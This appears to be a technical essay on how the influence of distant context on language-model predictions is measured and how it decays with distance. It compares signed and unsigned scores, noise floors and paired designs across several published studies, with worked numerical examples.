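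Σ *p*(*w*) · *g*(*w*) = Σ *p*(*w*) · ∇*p*(*w*) / *p*(*w*) = Σ ∇*p*(*w*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*w*) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a small change to the earlier token's embedding can raise some of them only by lowering others. This is true wherever the token is, so the average signed score is exactly zero both for the word just before the prediction and for a word 100,000 tokens back.

The average squared length of the gradient doesn't vanish:

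Σ *p*(*w*) · ‖*g*(*w*)‖² = trace of the Fisher information matrix for that token

The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Liu and colleagues show that it is proportional to the average KL divergence from tiny random nudges to the embedding. The trace is zero only if no small nudge has a first-order effect on any probability.

For example, suppose "veil" has a probability of 0.20, all other words together have 0.80, and the embedding is a single number. As that number rises, the probability of "veil" increases at a rate of 0.1. The slope of the log-probability is 0.1/0.20 = 0.5 for "veil" and −0.1/0.80 = −0.125 for the rest. The average slope, weighted by probability, is 0.20 × 0.5 − 0.80 × 0.125 = 0. The weighted average of the squared slopes is 0.0625.

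Gradient times input also averages to zero, since it multiplies every gradient by the same embedding. If the targets came from the model's own distribution, a signed profile of either score would be flat at zero, even for a model that relied heavily on distant text.

Real text follows a different distribution, *r*(*w*). The average gradient is then Σ [*r*(*w*) − *p*(*w*)] · *g*(*w*), because Σ *p*(*w*) · *g*(*w*) is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. This average depends on the model's errors as well as its sensitivity, and it is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Always choosing the most likely word also breaks the identity. In the example, if "coat" alone had the remaining 0.80, only its slope of −0.125 would count.

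### Why small signed gains shrink faster

Removing or replacing text is a finite change, so the identity for gradients no longer applies. Let *p* now be the model's distribution with some distant text and *q* its distribution without it. When the next token is *w*, the gain from the distant text is log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]. Assume the model is calibrated in a strong sense: given the full context, the next token really does follow *p*. The average gain is then

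Σ *p*(*w*) · log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)] = KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

If the shift from *q* to *p* is small, the logarithm is close to [*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)] / *q*(*w*). The gains and losses then cancel to first order, because the shifts in probability add up to zero. What remains depends on the squares of the shifts. With absolute values there is no cancellation, and the first-order term survives:

average signed gain ≈ ½ Σ [*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)]² / *q*(*w*)

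average absolute change ≈ Σ |*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)|

Liu and colleagues derive the quadratic behaviour of the KL divergence, but not the comparison with the absolute change.

Suppose a model is choosing between two words, each with a probability of 0.50 without the distant text, and the text raises the first to 0.52. The first word comes next 52% of the time, for a gain of 0.0392 nats, and the second comes next 48% of the time, for a loss of 0.0408 nats. Weighted by how often they occur, the gain is 0.0204 nats and the loss is 0.0196 nats. The signed average is the difference between them, 0.0008 nats, while the unsigned average is their sum, 0.040 nats.

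| Probability of the first word with the distant text | Signed average (nats) | Unsigned average (nats) | Net-to-gross ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.52 | 0.0008 | 0.040 | 0.02 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

Halving the shift from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the unsigned average but quarters the signed one. If typical shifts fall with distance as a power law with exponent *a*, the unsigned profile has exponent *a* and the signed profile has exponent 2*a*. With *a* = 0.6, the unsigned average falls by a factor of 16 between 100 and 10,000 tokens back, and the signed average falls by a factor of 250. Both profiles describe the same model using the same text in the same way, but because 0.6 is below 1 and 1.2 is above it, most of the influence is far away in the unsigned profile and nearby in the signed one.

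KL divergence behaves like the signed gain here, although it is unsigned. Its profile should therefore fall about twice as steeply on logarithmic axes as a profile of absolute changes or gradient norms. Taking the square root of the average divergence makes the profiles more comparable.

Other choices of scale matter less than whether the scores are signed. Barenholtz found a mean decay exponent of 1.04 when measuring gains in perplexity and 1.18 when measuring the same gains in nats.

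The doubled exponent depends on three assumptions, one of which is that shifts become smaller with distance. They might instead stay the same size and become rarer. If context moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.60 for one target in 100 at short range, and for one in 1,000 at long range, the signed and unsigned averages both fall tenfold and their exponents are equal. Real profiles could lie anywhere between these two cases, so a signed exponent between one and two times the unsigned one would be unsurprising.

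Another assumption is that shifts are small compared with the probabilities themselves. If the beekeeping line always raises the probability of "veil" from 0.02 to 0.20, and the model is calibrated, the net-to-gross ratio is about 0.48 (treating all other words as one). Effects this strong remain visible in a signed average for the targets they affect, though they may still disappear in an average over a whole chapter.

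The last assumption is that the model is calibrated. If the true distribution is *r*, the average gain is KL(*r* ‖ *q*) − KL(*r* ‖ *p*), which can be negative. For example, if the distant text moves the model's probability from 0.50 to 0.52 but the true probability is still 0.50, the signed average is −0.0008 nats. It would be +0.0008 if the true probability were 0.52. The unsigned average is 0.040 in both cases.

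### The false floor in unsigned profiles

Cancellation can also remove noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example from image recognition, using a variant of integrated gradients. Restoring the sign of the gradient at each step made the background scores largely cancel because their signs kept alternating, while scores on the object usually kept the same sign. The overlap between the highlighted area and the object rose from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, though another of the paper's measures got worse.

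Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. Suppose each measured score is the true effect plus random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Averaging signed scores over more targets brings the average noise closer to zero. But if the noise is normally distributed, its average absolute value stays at about 0.8σ however many targets there are.

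Noise can come from the network's arithmetic. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of internal connections in Pythia models, used 32-bit numbers because a common 16-bit format produced numerical discrepancies. Erasing or replacing a word can also add noise because it makes the text odd.

For the next table, we assume that a token at distance *d* has a positive true effect of 1/*d* nats and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 nats.

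| Distance (tokens) | True effect (nats) | Average absolute score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0041 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0040 |

The unsigned profile flattens near 0.004, which looks like a long tail of influence. A line through its values at 100 and 10,000 tokens gives a decay exponent of 0.20, although the true exponent is 1. Adding up the scores makes the error worse. The band from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens back has a true total of 2.3 nats, but its absolute scores add up to about 36.

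Distant influence can look too small in a signed profile and too large in an unsigned one. Noise also produces a gap between the two profiles, so a gap alone doesn't show that real positive and negative effects are cancelling.

### Split-half products and placebo perturbations

One way to remove the floor is to measure each effect twice with independent noise and multiply the results. If the true effect is *s* and the two errors are *e*₁ and *e*₂, then

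(*s* + *e*₁)(*s* + *e*₂) = *s*² + *s*·*e*₁ + *s*·*e*₂ + *e*₁·*e*₂

The last three terms average to zero over many targets, leaving the average of *s*². The square root of that average is an unsigned measure of typical influence without the floor. Real positive and negative effects don't cancel, since both have positive squares. Noise can still make individual products negative, and the researcher has to keep these in the average because setting them to zero would bring back part of the floor.

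Xiang uses a version of this method. He had eight continuations for most pairs of prompts and wanted to estimate the squared size of the difference they share. Squaring the average over the eight would add a bias of one eighth of the variance between them, which would make the decay look slower than it is. He instead multiplies the differences from two separate continuations and averages over all 28 pairs of continuations. Some of his earlier runs lack the data for this correction, and he reports that their exponents at long distances are therefore too low.

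The two measurements must share the effect but not the noise. For a distance profile, a researcher could replace the same token with two different placeholders and score the same target each time. Both measurements should come from the same document. If a type of token raises the target's score in half of all documents and lowers it in the other half, products of measurements from different documents average to zero, so the effects cancel again. Anything that differs between the two measurements counts as noise, including Xiang's changes of direction between continuations.

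The method removes the bias but can require a lot of data. In the example above, the product at 1,000 tokens averages 0.000001, with random variation of about 0.000025 per target. Detecting that average at two standard errors takes about 2,500 targets. At 10,000 tokens the effect is a tenth as large, so its square is a hundredth as large and detection takes about 25 million targets. Averaging over many tokens at similar distances would help only if their errors are independent.

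Another approach is a placebo perturbation, which disturbs the model like the real one but should not have the effect under study. To test whether Ilse's profession matters, a researcher could replace a word in an irrelevant sentence at the same distance, since noise may vary with position, and record the unsigned score. If replacing "beekeeper" produces no higher a score on average than the placebo, the experiment gives no evidence that the profession matters. Running identical text twice is a weaker placebo because it measures only variation in the computation itself.

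*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes such a comparison. Adding selected connections to a reduced version of a model raised its accuracy on the task they came from by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with only 1 to 3 points for the same number of random connections. In Haklay and colleagues' work, the 3.9% difference between lists made by the same method serves a similar purpose.

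Subtracting the placebo's average absolute score from that of the real change underestimates weak effects. At 1,000 tokens in the example, the average absolute score is 0.00407 nats for the real change and 0.00399 for the placebo. The difference of 0.00008 is less than a tenth of the true effect of 0.001. Subtracting the average squared scores works if the noise is independent of the effect and has the same variance in both conditions. The average squared score is *s*² + σ² for the real change and σ² for the placebo, where *s* is the true effect and σ² is the noise variance, so the square root of the difference is 0.001.

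## What distant text adds to prediction

Many studies score the same target twice, with a short context and with a longer one, and record the change in log-loss:

gain = log-loss with the short context − log-loss with the long context

The gain is a signed score for the whole block of added text, and researchers usually average it over thousands of targets.

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of an English text, and took the results to mean that letters more than about 100 back hardly help. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, recount that Wolfgang Hilberg later took the same data to mean that uncertainty about the next letter might keep falling as the guesser sees more text, with no floor.

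### From 200 tokens to 64,000

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) studied an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Perplexity came within about 1% of its value with unlimited context once the model had 150 tokens of newspaper text or 250 tokens of Wikipedia. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back in a 300-token context had no effect on the loss. Replacing the same stretch with random text raised the loss, so the model still used which words appeared there, perhaps as a rough guide to the topic. The useful range also depended on the word being predicted. Determiners such as "the" needed about 10 tokens of context, and infrequent words needed more than 200.

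Transformers extended the range, but by less than their context windows suggested. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which could read 8,192 tokens, on old books. Average perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context, and shuffling the text beyond that point even lowered perplexity slightly. But words whose last occurrence was more than 2,000 tokens back kept getting easier to predict with up to 8,000 tokens of context, and predictions on novels improved with up to about 5,000.

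The model had also learned to count chapters. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" appeared 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the log-loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000. Yet a word-for-word copy of the target passage stopped helping once it was more than 2,000 tokens away, even though it contained the exact words the model had to predict.

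Cífka and Liutkus scored individual context tokens by comparing predictions from short contexts with the prediction from a full context of 1,023 tokens. A token's differential score is the fall in the KL divergence between the two predictions when the short context grows to include that token. The score is negative if adding the token moves the short-context prediction further from the full-context one. The absolute values of the scores fell with distance roughly as a power law. In the study's separate loss curves, loss levelled off within 16–64 tokens of context for most parts of speech. The exception was proper nouns, which were the hardest words to predict from short contexts but became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens and kept improving.

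Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, went much further back. They ran three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on six books and doubled the context from 2,000 tokens up to 64,000, counting how many tokens became more and less likely at each doubling. The table gives the results for one of the models, Yi-6B. (The paper calls its averages perplexities, but the formula leaves out the exponential, so they are in nats.)

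| Context grows from | Tokens that became more likely | Tokens that became less likely | Average gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 52.6% | 43.7% | 0.027 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 52.0% | 43.8% | 0.023 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 0.018 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 45.8% | 39.8% | 0.013 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 39.8% | 35.4% | 0.009 |

The remaining tokens did not change, partly because the opening of a book has no earlier text to add. The average gain at every length is therefore the net result of a slight majority of improvements and a large minority of losses. The figures for the other two models were similar.

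The added text improved predictions most for nouns and adjectives and least for function words. It generally helped more with the first token of a word than with later ones, which a model can often guess from the start of the word. It also tended to help more when it contained many more copies of the five-token sequence ending in the target, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.53.

Hu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may also account for some of the fall in loss, since longer contexts made the models more confident even where their top guess was wrong. But greater confidence alone would lower the loss only if the model had been underconfident with the shorter context. If the model was already calibrated, becoming more confident without new information would raise its average log-loss, because the loss added by wrong predictions would exceed the loss removed by correct ones.

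Scheibner and colleagues also found that predictions of web text kept improving as context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Predictions of Wikipedia articles kept improving too, while those of poetry seemed to level off. With more context, most predictions became slightly less uncertain, and a growing share became almost certain. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty.

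### How much context a correct guess needs

A different approach is to ask how little context a model can manage with. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, define the minimal context length of a prediction as the smallest number of preceding tokens with which

- the model's most likely next token is the true one, and
- its probability exceeds that of the runner-up by at least 0.2.

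They sampled contexts from six collections, including news articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, and kept only those where the model met both conditions with the full text. Starting with the last 32 tokens, they extended the context by 16 tokens at a time in short documents and 64 in long ones, until the model met the conditions. They masked the earlier text so that the remaining tokens kept their original position numbers.

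The last 32–96 tokens were enough for prediction in roughly 80–90% of cases (the paper's abstract gives 75–80%). This held for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and even for contexts of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens.

The filter is biased towards easy predictions. It would exclude the "veil" example, where "veil" leads "coat" by only 0.05 (0.20 to 0.15), even though the beekeeping line 3,000 tokens back made "veil" ten times as likely. The measure also leaves out any gain after the first success. If the last 32 tokens give the true word a probability of 0.50 and the full text gives it 0.95, the minimal context length can still be 32, even though the rest of the text added 0.64 nats to the word's log-probability.

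Vakilian and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the true next token. They measured the shortest context that gives an output distribution close to that of the full text. Under a loose threshold, short contexts were still enough for most predictions. Under a strict threshold, the required lengths were spread much more evenly, at least when the comparison covered several candidate tokens. Some predictions needed nearly all of the text, since reproducing the model's full set of probabilities takes more context than getting the top word right.

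They then compared a model's prediction from the last 32 tokens with its prediction from the full context. Where the two differed enough, they changed the model's output by raising the probabilities of the tokens that the full context made more likely. This increased the word-overlap score of Llama-3-8B from 24.0 to 32.0 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The unmodified model apparently gave distant text too little weight on such questions.

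### The same targets at four context lengths

Some passages are harder to predict than others, and this variation can hide a small effect of context. A paired design avoids this problem by scoring the same tokens at every context length. In *Post-Boundary Bridge*, a paper on more efficient forms of attention, Yang (2026) took 128 stretches of web text, each 8,192 tokens long, and scored the last 64 tokens of each with four context lengths. For a standard transformer with 205 million parameters, the extra loss relative to the longest context was as follows.

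| Context (tokens) | Extra loss (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.2136 | 0.1759 to 0.2550 |
| 512 | 0.0387 | 0.0225 to 0.0570 |
| 2,048 | 0.0032 | −0.0014 to 0.0089 |
| 8,192 | 0 | |

Increasing the context from 128 to 512 tokens reduced the loss by 0.175 nats. The next fourfold increase, to 2,048 tokens, reduced it by 0.036, and the last reduced it by 0.003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two models that mixed local and full attention had similar losses.

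Extending the context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens improved Yi-6B's predictions by 0.050 nats, about 16 times the gain for Yang's model over nearly the same range. Extending it to 32,000 tokens added another 0.031 nats. Yi's gain is probably larger partly because Yi has about 30 times as many parameters and partly because the text was different. Yi was tested on whole books, whereas Yang cut the stretches from a stream of web pages joined end to end. Text several thousand tokens back in such a stream may come from an unrelated page and not help prediction.

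### Separating word order from word choice

Distant text could help merely by showing which words the author tends to use. Barenholtz set out to measure what the arrangement of the words adds beyond that, in five steps:

1. Take a target of 30 tokens from the middle of a document.
2. Compute its perplexity with no context, then with the last 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens before it.
3. Do the same with those context tokens in random order, leaving the target intact.
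4. For each doubling, divide the drop in perplexity by the number of tokens added, and subtract the scrambled result from the intact one.
5. Average the differences over the documents in a corpus and fit a power law.

Suppose that extending the context from 256 to 512 tokens lowers perplexity from 20.0 to 19.2 with intact text and from 40.0 to 39.7 with scrambled text. The drops are 0.8 and 0.3, so the arrangement of the text accounts for 0.5. Dividing this by the 256 added tokens gives about 0.002 per token, at a distance of 362 tokens (the geometric mean of 256 and 512).

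Barenholtz applied this to 449 documents in ten corpora, including English fiction and news, TED talks in five languages, and spontaneous speech, using Llama-3.1-8B. The mean decay exponent was 1.04, close to the value of 1 at which every tenfold band of distance contributes equally. The exponents for individual corpora ranged from 0.75 to 1.31.

The control experiments show why the scrambled baseline is necessary. On sequences of random tokens, where distant text can't contain information about the target, ordinary perplexity still fell with context length along an apparent power law, with an exponent of about 1.3. Presumably the model gradually adapts to the random text by spreading its probabilities more evenly. Subtracting the scrambled result removed almost all of this drop. The second probe model, Mistral-7B, gave the same broad pattern as Llama. Barenholtz also tested DNA and protein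 sequences, using models trained on such sequences, and did not find a clean power law.

The exact exponent is less certain than the general shape. Each fit uses only seven points, at distances from 11 to 724 tokens, so the fits don't cover longer contexts. A power law beat an exponential in all ten corpora, though only barely in the spontaneous speech. Slightly curved alternatives fitted two corpora a little better than the power law. For English fiction, the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.90 to 1.33, so that corpus alone can't show whether near or distant bands contribute more. Using a single random scramble also adds noise. In a smaller sample, averaging over 20 scrambles gave much cleaner fits and the same mean exponent of 1.04.

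When gains are measured in nats, the mean exponent is 1.18, so each tenfold band of distance adds about two-thirds as much as the one before. Averages of perplexity give more weight to difficult passages. A fall in perplexity from 200 to 180 counts twenty times as much as a fall from 10 to 9, although both are gains of 0.105 nats.

Equal gains in nats could not continue forever, because the average log-loss can't fall below zero. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the lowest achievable loss approaches a floor as context grows. If the distance from that floor falls as *n* to the power −γ for a context of *n* tokens, then the gain from one more token falls as *n* to the power −(γ + 1), so its decay exponent must be greater than 1. An exponent of 1.18 would correspond to γ = 0.18, a very slow approach to the floor.

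### What survives scrambling at long range

The main experiment scrambles the whole context. When the context grows from 512 to 1,024 tokens, the words nearest the target scatter over twice the distance, so the result doesn't isolate the order of the newly added text. Barenholtz therefore ran a second test that scrambled only one band of distance and left everything nearer in place. In all eight corpora tested, this measure fell faster than the original, with an exponent of about 1.3.

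A third test shuffled whole sentences but kept the words within each sentence in order. Suppose an early chapter of the novel contains "Ilse keeps the bees" and "Her brother mends the nets." A reader can still tell who does what if the two sentences are swapped, but not if all their words are scrambled together. Comparing intact text with shuffled sentences therefore measures the value of sentence order. Comparing shuffled sentences with scrambled words measures the value of what the sentences say, beyond the words they contain.

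The table lists the exponents. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much each tenfold band would add relative to the one before.

| Comparison | Decay exponent | Contribution relative to the previous band |
|---|---|---|
| Intact text and all words scrambled (perplexity) | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Intact text and all words scrambled (nats) | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| Intact text and one band scrambled | about 1.3 | 0.50 |
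| Intact text and shuffled sentences | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| Shuffled sentences and all words scrambled | 0.78 | 1.66 |

Sentence order gave almost no benefit beyond 100 tokens, so the benefit of more distant text comes from the content of its sentences. This fits the older finding that models still make some use of distant words when the order of those words no longer affects prediction, except that Llama also benefits from how distant words combine into sentences.

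Barenholtz concludes that the near-1 exponent belongs to the ordered context as a whole and can't be rebuilt from separate spans. That is a fair description, but it limits what we can infer from the exponent about distant text. When the nearby text is intact, as it is in normal use, the value of a distant passage's word order falls faster than 1/*d*. The one-band test doesn't measure the full benefit of distant words either, because it leaves out whatever they contribute when scrambled.

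### How few predictions can carry a large share of the gain

In Vakilian and colleagues' sample, fewer than a quarter of predictions needed more than about 100 tokens. Barenholtz found that text 100 to 1,000 tokens back adds nearly as much as text 10 to 100 tokens back. Both can be true, because Vakilian and colleagues counted predictions while Barenholtz added up gains.

Suppose the nearer band improves 20% of predictions by 0.5 nats each, and the farther band improves 5% of predictions by 2 nats each. Each band lowers the average loss by 0.1 nats, although 95% of predictions gain nothing from the farther one.

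Rare, large gains are unlikely to be the whole explanation. For long documents, Vakilian and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent between 1.5 and 2 to the distribution of minimal context lengths. With those exponents, each tenfold band of context length contains only 10–32% as many predictions as the one before. For the bands to contribute equally, the gain per affected prediction would have to grow by a factor of 3 to 10 from each band to the next. Such growth would soon reach a limit, because a word that starts with a probability of 0.02 can gain at most 3.9 nats.

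The rest would have to come from gains that the minimal context length doesn't measure, which occur when a correct prediction becomes more certain or a wrong one improves but stays wrong. For example, the true word gains 2.30 nats when its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, even if it still ranks far below the model's top prediction.

The bands are also less equal in other data. Yi-6B's figures imply a decay exponent of about 1.35 for the total gain between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens, and Yang's imply an exponent above 2. Neither set of figures has a scrambled baseline subtracted, so neither is a direct replication. But they suggest that the bands are nearly equal only for particular models and texts over a limited range, and that on web pages a small model may get almost all of the benefit of context from the last 500 tokens.

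### Different predictions behind the same average

Yang's gain of 0.0032 nats from the text between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens back could arise in several ways:

- Every prediction gains 0.0032 nats.
- One prediction in about 700 gains 2.30 nats, and the others don't change.
- Half of the predictions gain 0.5 nats, and the other half lose 0.4936.

In the last case, distant text changes the probability of every target by a factor of about 1.6, and removing it would alter the model's output everywhere. All three cases produce the same entry in the table. The confidence interval doesn't distinguish them because it describes the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of individual gains.

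Hu and colleagues' counts rule out the first pattern for their models, because many tokens became less likely when the context grew. But the counts record only the sign of each change, so the losses could be mostly tiny and cancel little of the gains, or as large as the gains and cancel nearly all of them. Small shifts are also hard to see in an average gain, because for a calibrated model the average gain depends on the square of the shift.

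A gain for a block of text also doesn't identify which words produced it, and opposing effects within the block can cancel even for a single prediction. When Barenholtz removed sentences one at a time, some effects were positive and others negative.

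## How sensitive the output is to distant tokens

An average gain close to zero can hide large effects that cancel out. Sensitivity studies avoid this by changing an earlier token and averaging how far the output or the internal vectors move, regardless of direction.

### Gradients in trained models

*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* bases its approach on Green's functions, which come from differential equations. A Green's function gives the response at one point of a system to a small disturbance at another, such as how far a stretched sheet sags at one point when a finger presses on another. In a language model, the disturbance is a tiny change to one token's embedding, and the response is the change in a later next-token prediction. The study computes these responses as gradients, takes the median sensitivity at each distance *r*, and reports it relative to the median at *r* =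 0, the token just before the prediction.

The models were Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and several from the Pythia family. The texts were books from Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia articles. Over the distances measured, a constant plus a power law described the medians much better than an exponential did:

median sensitivity ≈ γ + β · (*r* + 1)⁻ᵖ

The exponent *p* ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9, and was typically 0.8–0.9. An exponent below 1 would put most of the total sensitivity far from the prediction. At 0.7, each tenfold band of distance adds about twice as much as the one before, and at 0.9 it adds 1.26 times as much. This total is a gross effect, and summing medians estimates it fairly only if the median target is representative.

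The constant γ becomes important at long range. The table below uses *p* = 0.85 and invented values of 1 for β and 0.001 for γ.

| Distance (tokens) | Power law alone | With the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.0198 | 0.0208 |
| 1,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |

Fitting a plain power law, without the constant, to the last column between 100 and 1,000 tokens would give an exponent of 0.74 instead of 0.85. Exponents from studies that fit no constant are therefore not directly comparable with these. The constant could be a real property of the model, such as a slight sensitivity to the topic of every word in the context, or it could be the false floor that numerical noise creates in unsigned measures. The fit doesn't distinguish between the two. It also can't show what happens at 10,000 tokens, because Pythia models read at most 2,048.

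Numerical methods for differential equations often compute strong nearby interactions in detail and approximate the many weak distant ones more coarsely. A language model might do something similar, for example by storing summaries of distant passages instead of every token.

### Swapping real words

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, replaced whole words instead of slightly changing embeddings. They ran GPT-2 small on pairs of 600-word passages that differed in one word, choosing the replacement from another model's five most likely alternatives. At each later position, they measured the absolute difference between the two runs in the activation of every unit (one of the numbers in a layer's vector). They then averaged these differences over many passages and swaps, and divided each unit's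 averages by its average at distance zero.

The formula that fitted best in every layer mixes a power law with an exponential:

influence at distance *d* ≈ *c* · (*d* + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − *c*) · e⁻ᵇᵈ

The number *c* is the power law's share at distance zero. The next table shows the two parts for *c* = 0.27, *a* = 0.51 and *b* = 0.70. These values are close to the medians that Skrill and Norman-Haignere report for layers 11, 12 and 6 respectively. Because they come from different layers, the combination is only an illustration.

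| Distance (tokens) | Power-law part | Exponential part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.026 | effectively 0 |

The exponential part matters only for the nearest few words. In the last layer of GPT-2, the power-law part's total was about 20 times the exponential part's.

The profile also changed with depth. The median *c* rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11, and the median exponent *a* fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12. The power-law part therefore gives nearby and distant bands about equal weight in layer 3, but in layer 12 it gives each band three times the weight of the previous one. In LLaMA, a larger model, the power law's share also grew with depth, but the two decay rates changed little.

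The exponent of 0.51 is well below the 0.7–0.9 from the gradient study. The two studies used different models, changed the input by different amounts and measured different responses, any of which could explain the gap. One possibility is that the last layer's activations can change without changing the prediction. For instance, a change that raises all the logits by the same amount has no effect on the softmax output, but it still counts toward the absolute differences in activation.

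### Medians, means and rare large responses

The median, mean and maximum of the same data can have different decay exponents. Suppose 99 of 100 targets have a sensitivity of 1 to a token 10 positions back, and the other has a sensitivity of 10. At 1,000 positions back, 99 targets have a sensitivity of 0.02 and one still has 10.

| Summary | At 10 tokens | At 1,000 tokens | Decay exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
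| Median | 1 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If one target in 100 depends heavily on distant text, as "veil" depends on the beekeeping line, the median does not reflect it. The mean does, but a weak effect on all 100 targets could produce the same mean. The maximum doesn't show how rare the strong effect is. It also tends to grow as more targets are sampled, and a single numerical error can determine it.

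Sheriff (2026), in *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing*, found a large difference between a masked diffusion model's average and extreme responses to changes in distant tokens. Such a model fills in hidden tokens using the visible ones on both sides. In each trial, Sheriff hid a target token and a random selection of the other tokens in a 1,024-token stretch of web text. Sheriff then kept the visible tokens within distance *d* of the target and replaced those farther away with tokens from an unrelated text.

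The response is the total variation distance between the two predictions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the vocabulary). It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. The mean response fell quickly with distance, and an exponential fitted it slightly better than a power law (R² of 0.989 against 0.966). But the 95th percentile fell only from 0.999 at a distance of 1 to 0.72 at a distance of 64. In one trial in 20, replacing the text more than 64 tokens away moved at least 72% of the probability to different tokens.

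That figure is for all the distant text together, so it should fall more slowly than the influence of a single token. If each token's influence is proportional to 1/*d* and the target has 500 tokens on either side, then as *d* increases from 1 to 64, the total influence from beyond *d* falls to about a third, while the influence of a single token at *d* falls to a sixty-fourth. The replacement text may also have misled the model, which would add to the response. In some trials only a quarter of the tokens were visible, which left few clues near the target.

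The evidence for exponential decay is weak. The measurements stop at 64 tokens, and the decay scale is about 26 tokens at first and about 81 farther out, whereas an exponential has a single scale. Sheriff also notes that the information shared by pairs of words in ordinary text falls with distance as a power law when the surrounding text is hidden. Visible text near the target probably supplies much of what a distant word would add, which would make the average influence fall faster than that power law.

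A few strong effects also seem to account for much of the long-range average in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on three versions of a model from different stages of post-training (the training that follows learning to predict text). The experiment suppressed one step of the reasoning at a time and measured the resulting KL divergence in each later step, averaged over its tokens. In all three versions, more than 91% of adjacent pairs of steps had an effect above 0.01 nats. For steps at least 11 apart, only 17–26% of pairs exceeded 0.01 nats, but the mean effect was 0.011–0.022 nats.

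In the version with the highest figures, the 74% of distant pairs below the threshold contribute at most 0.0074 nats to the mean of 0.022, so the remaining 26% account for at least about two-thirds of the total effect.

### Small nudges and whole words

Removing or replacing a word can have a far larger or smaller effect than its gradient suggests.

Suppose the beekeeping line raises the log-odds of "veil" from −1.4 to 4.6, and so its probability from 0.20 to 0.99. Deleting the line would lower the log-probability by 1.61 nats. But the slope of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is one minus the probability, or 0.01 when the line is present. Multiplying this slope by the 6-unit change in log-odds gives an estimated drop of 0.06 nats, about 1/27 of the true effect.

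A gradient can also miss the potential effect of a word that currently gets almost no attention. If a distant word has an attention weight of 0.0001, the slope of that weight with respect to the word's match score is also about 0.0001. Raising the score by 9 would raise the weight to 0.45, because the softmax is exponential in the score, but a linear estimate from the gradient gives an increase of only about 0.0009. Replacing a filler word with a name that matters to the prediction could have an effect like this.

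Gradient norms can also overstate the effect of replacing a word, because they measure the response to a small change in its embedding in the steepest direction. Replacing the word moves the embedding in a direction that may be quite different. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 3% of its length along the steepest one.

If gradients were wrong by the same factor at every distance, the decay exponent would not change. But gradients can understate a word's influence when that word already determines what comes next. This may be more common at short range, which would make the decay look too slow. Gradients can also understate the influence of words that get almost no attention. Those words are probably more common at long range, which would make the decay look too fast. A gradient profile alone can't show which error is larger.

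### Positional scores with an unclear sign

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measures where influential words lie, but doesn't make clear whether its scores are unsigned. It uses layer conductance, a version of integrated gradients that calculates how much of an input's effect passes through each layer. The study moved a 10-word window through eight short texts one word at a time and left out words near the edges of each text. Every remaining word appeared once at every position, so differences in vocabulary can't explain how the scores vary with position.

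The four models, which included GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, gave more importance to recent words, and increasingly so in deeper layers. Three also gave extra importance to the first or second word. Windows of 50 words produced similar patterns.

Conductance scores are signed, and the paper's formulas don't take absolute values. Rahimi and colleagues divide each score by the sum of all the scores in the window. For example, scores of +3, −2 and +0.5 become +2, −1.33 and +0.33. The closer the sum is to zero, the larger the results become, so a few windows with nearly balanced scores could dominate the average.

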